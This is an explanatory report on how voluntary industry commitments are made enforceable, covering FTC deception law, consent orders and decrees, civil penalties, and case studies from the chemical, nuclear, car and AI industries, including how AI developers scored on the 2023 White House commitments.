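# Enforcing voluntary industry commitments: consent orders, compliance reporting and penalties

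## What makes a voluntary commitment enforceable?

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company or industry body makes without being legally required to. For example, banks promise to be patient with borrowers in financial trouble, and AI developers promise to test their models for dangerous abilities before release. Breaking such a promise is usually not illegal. Regulators can still act in some cases, mostly by accusing the company of misleading the people who believed the promise, then settling the accusation with an order that makes the promised conduct compulsory.

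Companies often make these promises as a group. A trade association promotes the common interests of its member businesses. A professional body sets standards of competence and conduct for its members, who are individual practitioners such as doctors or engineers. The term "industry body" covers both.

Suppose a trade association of forty electric heater makers announces on its website that every member will test its heaters for safety once a year. One member, Northfield, skips the test. What anyone can do about that depends on the legal form of the commitment.

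### Promise, code, contract, order, statute

| Form | Who can act on a breach | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Customers and the press; a regulator, if the promise misled consumers | Lost sales, bad publicity, possibly a deception case |
| Industry code | The industry body that adopted it | A warning, a sanction under the body's own rules, expulsion |
| Contract | The other party to the contract | Damages, sometimes a court order to perform |
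| Regulator's order | The regulator, usually through a court | Civil penalties, an injunction |
| Statute | The officials whom the statute names, sometimes injured people too | Whatever the statute provides, from a fine to the loss of a licence |

If Northfield has only announced its commitment on its website, customers can complain and buy their heaters elsewhere, but Northfield may face no other consequences. Under an industry code (a written set of rules that an industry association adopts for its members), the association can warn Northfield or expel it, though Northfield can still sell heaters after being expelled.

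An industry code can become a contract if every member must sign an agreement to follow it as a condition of joining. The association could then, in principle, sue a member that ignores the code. But it has little reason to sue because it depends on its members' fees, and the people who might be harmed, such as someone burned by an untested heater, are not parties to the agreement.

The state can enforce both orders and statutes, and they differ mainly in whom they cover. A statute on annual testing would cover every heater maker within its terms, including those that never promised anything, while an order covers only the parties to one case. If a regulator obtains an order against Northfield alone, the legal position of the other thirty-nine members stays roughly the same.

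### Who enforces promises in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency for consumer protection and competition. Its main power over broken promises comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The FTC (2025) defines a deceptive practice as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. "Material" means likely to influence the consumer's choice. Northfield is exposed to enforcement because it let buyers think it had tested its heaters when it had not, even though Section 5 doesn't require testing.

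According to the Congressional Research Service's *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices (UDAP) Enforcement Authority* (2022), when a company's conduct breaks no specific rule or statute, the FTC usually has to find in an administrative proceeding that the company acted unfairly or deceptively, and order it to stop, before seeking any monetary relief. For many years the agency avoided this requirement by asking federal courts for money along with an injunction, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). A company that breaks a voluntary commitment will therefore tend to receive an order first, and to owe money if it then violates the order.

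The same analysts sorted the FTC's tools by whom they bind. The agency's policy statements bind nobody, its formal trade regulation rules can bind every business within its jurisdiction, and an enforcement action binds only the parties. However, the FTC says it can seek civil penalties from non-parties who knowingly do what it has already condemned in another case, provided the order in that case came out of a litigated proceeding. It cannot seek these penalties on the basis of a consent order, which a regulator issues with the agreement of the party it accuses and usually without an admission of wrongdoing.

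A company that the FTC does not pursue may still face action by a state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. All fifty states and the District of Columbia have authorised their attorneys general to enforce a local statute against unfair or deceptive practices, according to OpenCasebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*. The statutes vary in breadth and in remedies. The remedies listed in the National Association of Attorneys General's *Consumer Protection 101* include injunctions, restitution for consumers and civil penalties, which a wrongdoer pays to the government without a criminal conviction.

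### Four things an enforceable commitment needs

Whatever its legal form, a commitment is enforceable only if its terms are precise enough to define a breach, there is a way to detect one, someone has the power to act on it, and the breach has a consequence.

The heater makers' duty, "Every member will test its heaters for safety once a year", leaves Northfield's lawyers room to dispute what it requires. It does not specify which models a member must test, against what standard, or whether an afternoon of testing in Northfield's own workshop counts. Nor does it specify what happens to a heater that fails, since the members promised only to test. A version that a court could apply might require each member to send every model on sale to an accredited laboratory by 31 December, for testing against a named standard, and to withdraw any model that fails.

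Loose wording can make it hard to tell whether a company has kept a commitment. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 into thirty yes-or-no indicators, each in the commitments' own words. Two of the researchers then judged independently, from public documents, whether each of sixteen companies had met each indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, about 76 per cent, and named ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreement. For example, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to say what would count as a failure to do that. Any scoring scheme would produce some disagreement, and the companies' uneven documentation added to it, but a duty would be hard to enforce in court if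 two careful readers disagreed a quarter of the time about whether a company had met it. The researchers recommended that each commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would be enough to show completion.

Detection is a separate problem, because even a clear duty cannot be enforced if only Northfield knows that it skipped the test. The association could require each member to publish its laboratory certificate, or it could send in an auditor. The 2023 AI commitments included very little checking of this kind. Wang and colleagues found that nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor them and that, apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did. A company could therefore keep its word without any outsider being able to tell, which is unfair to that company and helps its less careful rivals. Some of the commitments called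 for outside testing, but the AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that they gave no detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. A commentary in Tech Policy Press, *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, asked for auditing, monitoring and specific timelines. Timelines matter because a company without a deadline can always say that it plans to act later.

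Enforcement also requires someone who is able and willing to act. The heater association can discipline Northfield under its own rules, but it would lose a member's fees. It also has to be careful how it does so, because its members compete with one another, and competition law limits what competitors may agree to do to a rival. The FTC has no such conflict of interest, but it can choose to spend its time on other matters. Under Section 5 in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, it issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law and when a proceeding appears to be in the public interest. Its jurisdiction is also limited, because the FTC Act covers an association only if the association carries on business for its own profit or for that of its members. A group that exists to help forty companies sell heaters very probably qualifies, but a charity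 that made the same promise about heater safety might not.

Finally, the consequence of a breach has to cost the company more than the breach saves. If the association expels Northfield, the company may lose a logo on its packaging. Breaching a final FTC order costs more. *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025), in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, sets the maximum civil penalty at $53,088 for each violation, and each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation. If an order required Northfield to test by 31 December and it tested thirty days late, a court could impose at most 30 × $53,088, or about $1.6 million, for the delay. That would hurt a heater maker but not one of the largest technology companies, though penalties can be far larger when the violations are many or serious. The Congressional Research Service cites Facebook's $5 billion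 penalty for violating an earlier FTC order.

By this measure, the promise on the association's website states only half of a duty and provides no way to detect a breach. A regulator might treat a breach as deception, but the only certain consequence is embarrassment. A regulator can fill all of these gaps with a consent order. It can write the duty in terms that a court can apply and require compliance reports, which are written accounts of how the company is obeying. The regulator already has access to the courts and a scale of penalties. A legislature can do the same for a whole industry by statute, if its members can agree on one.

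### The AI commitments, 2023 to 2026

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the eight White House commitments in July 2023, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. Developers also began to publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) dates the company's framework to December 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several continents promised to publish such a framework before the next summit, in France (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), a one-page agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

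None of these created a legal duty when the companies signed or published it. In the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), the Biden administration called the promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended to keep to them until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The Seoul signatories also called their commitments voluntary. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties or enforcement mechanism, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves".

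Signatories that sell to American consumers, however, already had a duty under Section 5 not to mislead them, and a regulator can compare a public promise with what the company went on to do. The law firm Kelley Drye made this argument about the 2023 AI commitments in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just "Voluntary"*, soon after the White House announced them. It pointed out that the FTC had already brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programmes. The firm thought that at least some of the AI pledges were specific enough for the FTC to act on straight away, such as the one to test models internally and externally for a list of named risks. It conceded that others, with verbs like "developing" and "prioritizing", left the companies leeway.

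## Do companies keep commitments that nobody can enforce?

Some companies keep commitments that nobody can enforce. Twenty carmakers promised to put automatic brakes on nearly all their new cars for the American market, and all twenty had done so by 2023. Other industries have a worse record. US chemical companies that adopted a pollution code cut their emissions no faster than those that did not. AI companies seem to fall in between, but outsiders have mostly had to judge them by what the companies publish.

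Companies choose whether to make a promise, which makes the effect of promising hard to measure. If only the heater makers with good laboratories join the annual testing pledge, their heaters will be safer than other heaters whether or not the pledge changes anything. The pledge can also look less effective than it is, if makers with bad safety records join to improve their image. Researchers call this a selection effect, and it complicates nearly all the evidence on voluntary commitments.

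### The chemical industry's code

In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the most prominent trade association in the US chemical industry, launched a code called Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study by King and Lenox, traced the code to a collapse in the industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Polls showed that people who did not live near a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little to restore its reputation alone.

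The CMA made the code a condition of membership. It covered more than 100 management practices but set no pollution targets. Members had to work towards "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", and each company chose how much to reduce and how. King and Lenox noted that a company could satisfy this by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each year, companies assessed their own progress and sent the CMA the result, signed by the chief executive, with no outside check required. A CMA board member described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The CMA's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but at the time of the study it had never done so.

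King and Lenox tested whether the code changed anything by using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned roughly a third of the facilities. The other chemical companies were the comparison group.

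King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity instead of using raw tonnage, because the inventory includes both chemical weapons and food colouring. They based the weights on the size of spill at which federal law requires emergency action. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated each facility's relative emissions as RE = E − E*, where E is its weighted emissions and E* is the amount predicted for a facility of that size in that sector and year. A positive score meant that a facility was dirtier than its peers.

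Companies with dirtier facilities were more likely to join the programme, as were large and well-known companies. King and Lenox suggested that dirty companies had the most to learn from other members and the most need of protection from critics. In a regression that controlled for differences such as size and starting emissions, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference between companies. But this second method estimates the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme slowed its members' improvement, and more confident that it did not speed it up.

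The programme may have done more good than a comparison of members with non-members suggests. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. The pace picked up after 1990, mostly among non-members, while members kept cutting at about their old rate. King and Lenox thought the code might have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it, in which case some of its benefit would appear in the non-members' results. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

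Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, returned to the question with data up to 2001 and objected to parts of the earlier method. King and Lenox had estimated changes in output partly from a production ratio that factories report themselves, and factories filled it in inconsistently. One whose output fell by 20 per cent might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. The selection problem also remained, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for something that would push a company into Responsible Care without directly changing emissions at the plant they were studying. They used the company's other plants. If local politics forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, it becomes cheaper for Dow to join the programme, but nothing changes directly at its plant in Louisiana. (This assumes that Dow does not simply carry the new technology from one plant to the other, which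 they tested for.)

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's sample covered 2,735 plants and 1,523 companies. Plants whose owners had joined the programme did not reduce their pollution per employee relative to comparable plants outside it. In several versions of the analysis, their toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee rose by 7 to 9 per cent relative to the others. The average plant was cutting that figure by about 6 per cent a year, so joining cancelled out roughly a year of progress. The researchers also found signs that the companies that joined were the ones that had the most trouble reducing pollution, which would make the programme look worse than it was in a simple comparison. Even after correcting for this, they found no benefit on average.

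Both studies mostly describe a code without outside checks. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had since replaced its codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limited their conclusion to programmes that resemble Responsible Care before 2002.

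### Self-regulation with a regulator behind it

American nuclear operators police themselves through an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which has a much better reputation than the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA). King and Lenox cited Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. INPO had fewer companies to deal with than the CMA, and government regulation reduced competition among them. It could also turn to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". When King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice shown the Commission its assessment of an operator. The Commission could then inspect the operator itself, and in one of the two cases it ordered a shutdown.

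An operator that ignores INPO therefore risks an inspection by a regulator that can close its plant. King and Lenox hypothesized on this basis that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company's performance and are independent enough to punish it. The evidence for this is thin, because INPO is a single case without a comparison group and differed from Responsible Care in several ways at once.

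In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied a sample of US industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 that had committed to regulate themselves. Facilities followed through on this commitment more often when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They followed through less often when they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law.

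To explain why surveillance helps and threats do not, Short and Toffel argue that facilities regulate themselves partly because they think it is right, and that a regulator's choice of tools can strengthen or weaken this motive. A facility that signs up to escape a threat may lose interest once the threat has gone. Regulators may also threaten the facilities they trust least, so some of those facilities may have been less likely to keep their commitments even without the threat. Either way, Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

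Toffel and Short found a similar split in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a study of facilities that had promised to police themselves. They reported that these facilities went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators scrutinised them less. But the strong evidence for both effects came from facilities with clean records. They found no such evidence among facilities with a history of problems, so the study gives little reason to think that a promise will reform a careless company. All these facilities were also already subject to a statute, whereas a typical voluntary commitment covers things that no law requires.

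### The carmakers' braking pledge

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit group, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, called on carmakers to pledge to make it standard. Twenty carmakers signed the pledge. Together they represented more than 99 per cent of the US market, according to NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most their 2018 vehicles automatic emergency braking*.

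The pledge was easy to check. Each company had to fit autobrake to at least 95 per cent of the light vehicles it built for the US market in the year to 31 August 2023. According to Automotive Fleet's *Automakers Fulfill Autobrake Pledge for Light-Duty Vehicles*, the system also had to pass a test with trials at 12 and 25 miles per hour, slowing the car by at least 10 miles per hour in one trial or by 5 in both. That is a modest standard, since a car that slows from 25 to 15 miles per hour passes but still hits the obstacle.

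The carmakers moved at very different speeds. Four had met the target by 2019 and ten by 2020, but IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) also reported that five of the twenty were still fitting the system to fewer than half of their vehicles. Stellantis raised the share of its vehicles with the system from 43 per cent in 2021 to more than 95 per cent a year later, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reported that the last five companies, including General Motors, Kia and Porsche, met the target only in the final year.

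It's hard to know how much of this the pledge caused. Nearly every carmaker signed it, so there is no group of non-signatories for comparison, and some companies might have fitted the brakes anyway. The late rush suggests that the pledge had some effect, because cheaper technology alone would have given so many of the slowest companies no particular reason to jump to 95 per cent just before a deadline. S&P Global's *Automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge for light-duty vehicles in the US* pointed out that the companies had made the feature standard years before any law required it.

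The pledge may also have been worth keeping. IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* forecast that the pledge would prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025, based on IIHS research in which systems combining a collision warning with automatic braking halved rear-end crashes. Progress was slower on a separate target for heavier vehicles, which was not due until September 2025. When the first four companies had met the target for lighter vehicles, only two of the five companies that made heavier ones had fitted the system to any of them.

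### How AI companies scored on the 2023 commitments

No comparable yearly count exists for the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. The closest substitute is a study by Wang and colleagues, which scored sixteen companies against thirty indicators. On average, the companies met 53 per cent of them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6 per cent. Apple did not sign until July 2024, so it had the least time to comply. Lack of time is a less convincing explanation for the September group's lower average, because both groups had more than fifteen months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspected that the July signatories' existing practices were already closer to what the commitments described. That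 would be a selection effect, and it would mean that the early signatories' high scores are weak evidence of whether signing changed their behaviour.

The lowest score was for securing model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's permission. The companies had promised to limit access to the weights, store them securely and run a programme to detect insider threats. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another, either of which is the lowest for any of the eight commitments. The figures differ because the paper lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero but gives it full marks in the table of results.

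A company that scored zero on weight security may still have protected its weights, because the scores are based only on companies' own public documents, not on leaks or press reports. Silence about security is understandable, since a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. It is harder to excuse for the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws, because a bounty attracts more reports if people know about it. The average score on that promise was only 34 per cent.

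Some scores were also too generous. The companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that made no such models received the points automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84 per cent. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even where a company was doing something else that worked against the same goal. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

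Companies' own accounts of their progress were no more reliable. Meta counted its public releases about its models as information sharing, but Wang and colleagues gave that point only for information that was not already public. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for finding security flaws, but had not said that the programme covered its AI systems. Anthropic had at least published a page listing each of its commitments beside the actions it had taken. Such a page makes a company's claims easier to check, although it does not show whether the actions were enough.

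The study's largest gap is that Wang and colleagues did not measure what the companies were doing in early 2023, so readers cannot tell from the scores how much of the 53 per cent would have happened without the commitments. They recommended that future signatories publish a report within about six months, partly to show whether they had changed anything.

### Safety frameworks and their revisions

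A company can also keep its commitments easily if it commits to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A developer that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most could improve a great deal without devising new practices.

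Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that the benchmark is demanding for such a young field, and one of them had led the work that proposed it. They also scored the frameworks as written, and a developer may do more or less than its framework states. More tellingly, most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. Several developers measured their risk against that of their competitors, which would allow standards to fall across the whole industry. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, so even their own staff may have no formal way to find out whether the company is following its framework.

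At least four developers appear to have missed a much simpler commitment. The sixteen Seoul signatories agreed to publish a framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Later that year, Stelling and colleagues counted only twelve companies in total that had published one. Some of the others may have issued documents that the researchers did not count as frameworks, but the deadline was clear, and there was no penalty for missing it.

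A developer that writes its own framework can also change it. When Anthropic revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in May 2025, outside observers thought several of the changes weakened it, but none of them could demand a justification or impose a consequence (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). Rost made the same point about OpenAI, which in mid-2024 dissolved its "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people.

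Companies sometimes have good reason to revise a framework. A test that seemed sensible in 2023 may not work on the models of 2025. But outsiders often can't tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that had made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification, and observed that outsiders need a log of changes, with reasons, to judge such revisions. Under a contract or a regulator's order, by contrast, a company would normally need someone else's agreement before it could relax the terms.

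Rost's study also includes a broader 2026 rating of six arrangements that govern AI or have been proposed as models for governing it, based on six tests from political theory. Developers' voluntary commitments did worst, failing four tests, including accountability. US regulation of AI medical devices, where the regulator can order recalls, received the top mark for accountability. These are one analyst's judgements, and Rost warned that the sample could not separate the effect of weak institutions from the effect of very capable AI, since both are present in the case of the leading developers.

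### What separates kept promises from broken ones

| Commitment | What counted as keeping it | Who checked | Power behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2002 | "Ongoing reduction", at a level each company chose | The company itself | Expulsion, which the CMA had not used by 2000 | Members improved no faster than non-members |
| INPO | Meeting INPO's standards | INPO | A regulator able to close plants | Lower accident risk, in one scholar's judgement |
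| Braking pledge | A working system on 95 per cent of vehicles by a set date | IIHS, NHTSA and the public, from companies' figures | No penalty | All twenty companies met it |
| White House AI commitments | Mostly undefined | Nobody officially | No penalty for a breach as such | Public evidence for 53 per cent of indicators |

With so few cases, and so many differences between them, nobody can isolate the factor that mattered most. But they do allow some comparisons.

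A clear target seems to matter more than plentiful data. The chemical industry was one of the most closely measured in the country, and anyone could look up a factory's emissions in the federal inventory. Responsible Care still did not work, perhaps because its code contained no figure to compare the emissions with. The braking pledge had a numerical target, a test and a deadline, so a carmaker at 43 per cent was visibly behind. The AI commitments have neither a clear target nor plentiful data.

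However, a high rate of kept promises may mean only that the promises were easy to keep, because companies are more willing to accept a precise target when they expect to meet it with little effort. The carmakers agreed to a precise but undemanding test of their brakes. The AI scores show a similar pattern. All sixteen companies published reports on what their models can do, which also advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. Pausing development could be a far greater burden on a developer than publishing reports or sharing information, and that is where Stelling and colleagues found phrases like "may consider".

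Outsiders can check whether companies keep a commitment even without the power to punish them. NHTSA put the carmakers' reports in a public docket, so anyone could see which companies were behind. Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, helped monitor the pledge, according to the Cars.com article *IIHS, Consumer Reports*. The figures came from the manufacturers, but a false claim about brakes would be risky because anyone can buy the car and test it. Outsiders can't test an AI developer's security arrangements this way, so a similar system for AI would need auditors with access to the company.

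The threat of law is the most ambiguous factor. It probably helped INPO, whose members knew that the regulator could close a plant. But it can also lead companies to make promises they have little interest in keeping. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite Givel, who used previously confidential industry documents to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to prevent regulation. If Givel was right, the code could serve its purpose without reducing pollution, as long as legislators believed in it. It is harder to satisfy officials with a public statement when they already have the power to act against a particular company.

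In January 2025, after AI developers in the United States had made their first commitments, President Trump revoked the previous administration's federal AI safety requirements. Rost argued that this reduced the outside constraint on developers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risk remained voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of these practices legal requirements.

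## How does a consent order work?

A consent order settles an accusation, and it binds the company as firmly as an order issued after the company had fought the case and lost. The FTC needs "reason to believe" that a company broke the law before it can issue one, so a company's promise is not enough by itself. If Northfield, the heater maker, announces annual safety tests and carries them out, the FTC has no accusation to settle, even if making the tests compulsory might be useful. If Northfield skips the tests, the FTC can allege deception and negotiate a consent order.

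### From investigation to final order

The FTC usually investigates in private. In a consumer protection case, it can serve a civil investigative demand, which requires the recipient to produce documents, testify or answer written questions. Northfield might have to hand over its laboratory invoices and its emails about the website announcement. Northfield could ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand. If it refused to comply, the FTC would have to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and Northfield would risk punishment if it defied the court.

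If FTC staff think they have a case, they draft a complaint. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Opportunity to submit a proposed consent order* normally lets a company under investigation propose a settlement before the FTC issues that complaint. The company signs the agreement, and the staff then send it to the commissioners, who may reject it.

The rules set some of the terms Northfield must sign. It must admit the facts that give the FTC jurisdiction, such as that it sells heaters across state lines, and give up any further hearing and all rights to challenge the order in court. It may add that it does not admit breaking the law. The agreement must also provide that the complaint may be used to interpret the order and that no outside understanding can change the order's terms. If the order specifies an accredited laboratory, for example, Northfield cannot rely on an FTC lawyer's assurance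 over the phone that testing in its own workshop would do.

The commissioners then vote. Congress designed the FTC to have five commissioners, but by July 2026 it had two. A tie leaves the agency unable to act, even if the company is ready to accept the order. That month the staff had negotiated a consent order with IonQ, a quantum computing company that was buying the chipmaker SkyWater for $1.8 billion. Chairman Andrew Ferguson would have approved the order, but Commissioner Mark Meador saw too little evidence that the deal would harm competition. According to Mondaq's *The FTC's Two-Commissioner Deadlock's Impact On Antitrust Policy*, the deal closed on 1 August without conditions.

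If the commissioners accept an agreement, the FTC publishes it with the complaint and an explanation, usually for 30 days of public comment. It can then withdraw its acceptance or make the order final. The commissioners can also issue the order first and take comments afterwards. The FTC did not invite comments on proposed settlements until 1967. A consent order normally takes effect as soon as the FTC serves it on the company, whereas most contested orders take effect after 60 days. Mondaq's *FTC Updates (September 14–25, 2026)* (2026) reported that the FTC amended its Rules of Practice in September 2026, so some of these details may have changed.

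### Why companies sign

A company that contests the complaint first goes before an administrative law judge, who hears evidence and writes an initial decision. Either side can appeal to the commissioners who issued the complaint. The company can take its case to a federal appeals court only after the commissioners rule.

In 2013 the FTC accused LabMD, a small medical testing laboratory, of careless data security, and LabMD fought the case all the way to an appeals court. The administrative law judge dismissed the case in 2015, the commissioners overruled the judge in 2016, and the appeals court threw out their order in 2018, four years after LabMD had stopped operating.

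Most companies would rather avoid this. PYMNTS lists litigation costs and damage to reputation among their reasons for settling. If Northfield settles without an admission, customers who sue it over the same heaters also can't quote one in court. Northfield can also negotiate the terms. For example, it may get until March to find a laboratory, while a contested order might have given it until January.

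In return, Northfield gives up its hearing and its appeal, and accepts duties, backed by civil penalties, that may outlast everyone who negotiated them.

These incentives apply to innocent companies too. If a defence would cost more than compliance, a company may sign even when it expects to win. A consent order is therefore weak evidence that the company broke the law. The "reason to believe" requirement offers only limited protection, because the commissioners decide whether they have met it and courts don't normally review that decision after a settlement.

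### How far an order can reach

The simplest order against Northfield would forbid it to misrepresent its safety tests. Northfield could comply by deleting the announcement from its website, without testing any more heaters. To make Northfield do what it promised, the FTC has to ask for more than a ban on misrepresentation.

Lawyers call this "fencing-in" relief, meaning terms that go beyond the original misconduct to stop the company from repeating it in another form. The Supreme Court allows such terms if they are reasonably related to the violation. In *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965), the company had advertised its shaving cream on television by appearing to shave sandpaper, which was actually loose sand on a sheet of plexiglass. The FTC prohibited undisclosed mock-ups of this kind in the company's advertising for any product, and the Court upheld the order because the company could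 easily have used the same trick to sell something else.

Courts have since looked at how serious and deliberate the violation was, how easily the company could transfer it to other products, and whether the company had broken the law before. By those standards, an order against Northfield could probably cover false safety claims about its fans and kettles. Compulsory testing is a larger step, but it is clearly connected to a false claim about testing, whereas a rule about Northfield's pension scheme would not be.

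In a settlement, however, the company has waived its right to ask a court whether the terms are reasonable. Its lawyers can still cite the legal limit in negotiations, but how much that helps depends on how badly the company wants to settle. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Lauds Success at FTC, Calls for Consent Decree Reform*, Senator Ted Cruz complained of "multi-decade orders that go far beyond correcting for any alleged misdeed".

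### Consent orders and consent decrees

The FTC can also take some cases straight to federal court, where a settlement usually becomes a consent decree. *Explaining consent decree* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the parties negotiate the terms and a judge signs them. People often use "consent order" and "consent decree" interchangeably, but the differences matter once a company disobeys the terms or wants to be released from them.

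| | Consent order | Consent decree |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | The commissioners, by vote | A judge |
| How the regulator enforces it | It brings a new case in a federal court | It goes back to the court that issued the decree |
| Main sanction | Civil penalties and injunctions | Contempt of court |
| Who can change it | The commissioners | The court |
| Usual length | 20 years | No automatic expiry |

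Contempt means disobeying a court. A judge can fine a company for each day it keeps disobeying, or order it to compensate the people it harmed. Deliberate defiance can also lead to criminal punishment, including prison for the individuals responsible. The court already has the case and knows its history, so the regulator does not have to start again.

A decree is also harder to reverse for political reasons than an FTC order. New commissioners can vote to drop an FTC order, but to end a decree they would need the agreement of a judge they did not appoint. If the other side objects, the party seeking the change generally has to show that the facts or the law have changed significantly, under the standard the Supreme Court set in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992).

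### How orders end

FTC orders once had no time limit. In 1995 the agency decided that new orders would ordinarily end after 20 years. From January 1996 it applied the same limit to existing orders, which ended thousands of them at once, according to the FTC. The FTC's policy notice says the limit does not ordinarily apply if the government has alleged in court that the company violated the order.

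Google, Meta, Snap, Uber and X are all under 20-year orders, according to MLex (2026). Ferguson told MLex that he doubted whether any standard length made sense, and that an order's length "should fit the crime and the risk of recurrence". He had asked staff to compare the FTC with other agencies but had set no date for a decision. Mondaq's *The FTC's 20-Year Consent Order Policy Is Burdensome and Unfair*, which argues the case for companies, reports that 86 per cent of the orders the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued between May 2023 and May 2025 will end after five years. Some recent FTC orders are also shorter. Gateway, a pet cremation business, received a ten-year order in November 2025.

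A company that wants to end its order early can petition the commissioners. The FTC (2000) requires it to argue that the law or the facts have changed, or that the public interest requires a change, and to support the request with a sworn statement of facts. X filed such a petition in May 2026, asking the FTC to cancel its 2022 order or end it that December, more than 15 years early. According to the FTC (2026), X argued that everyone responsible for the original failures had left, that other privacy rules already covered the same issues, and that ending the order would help American leadership in AI.

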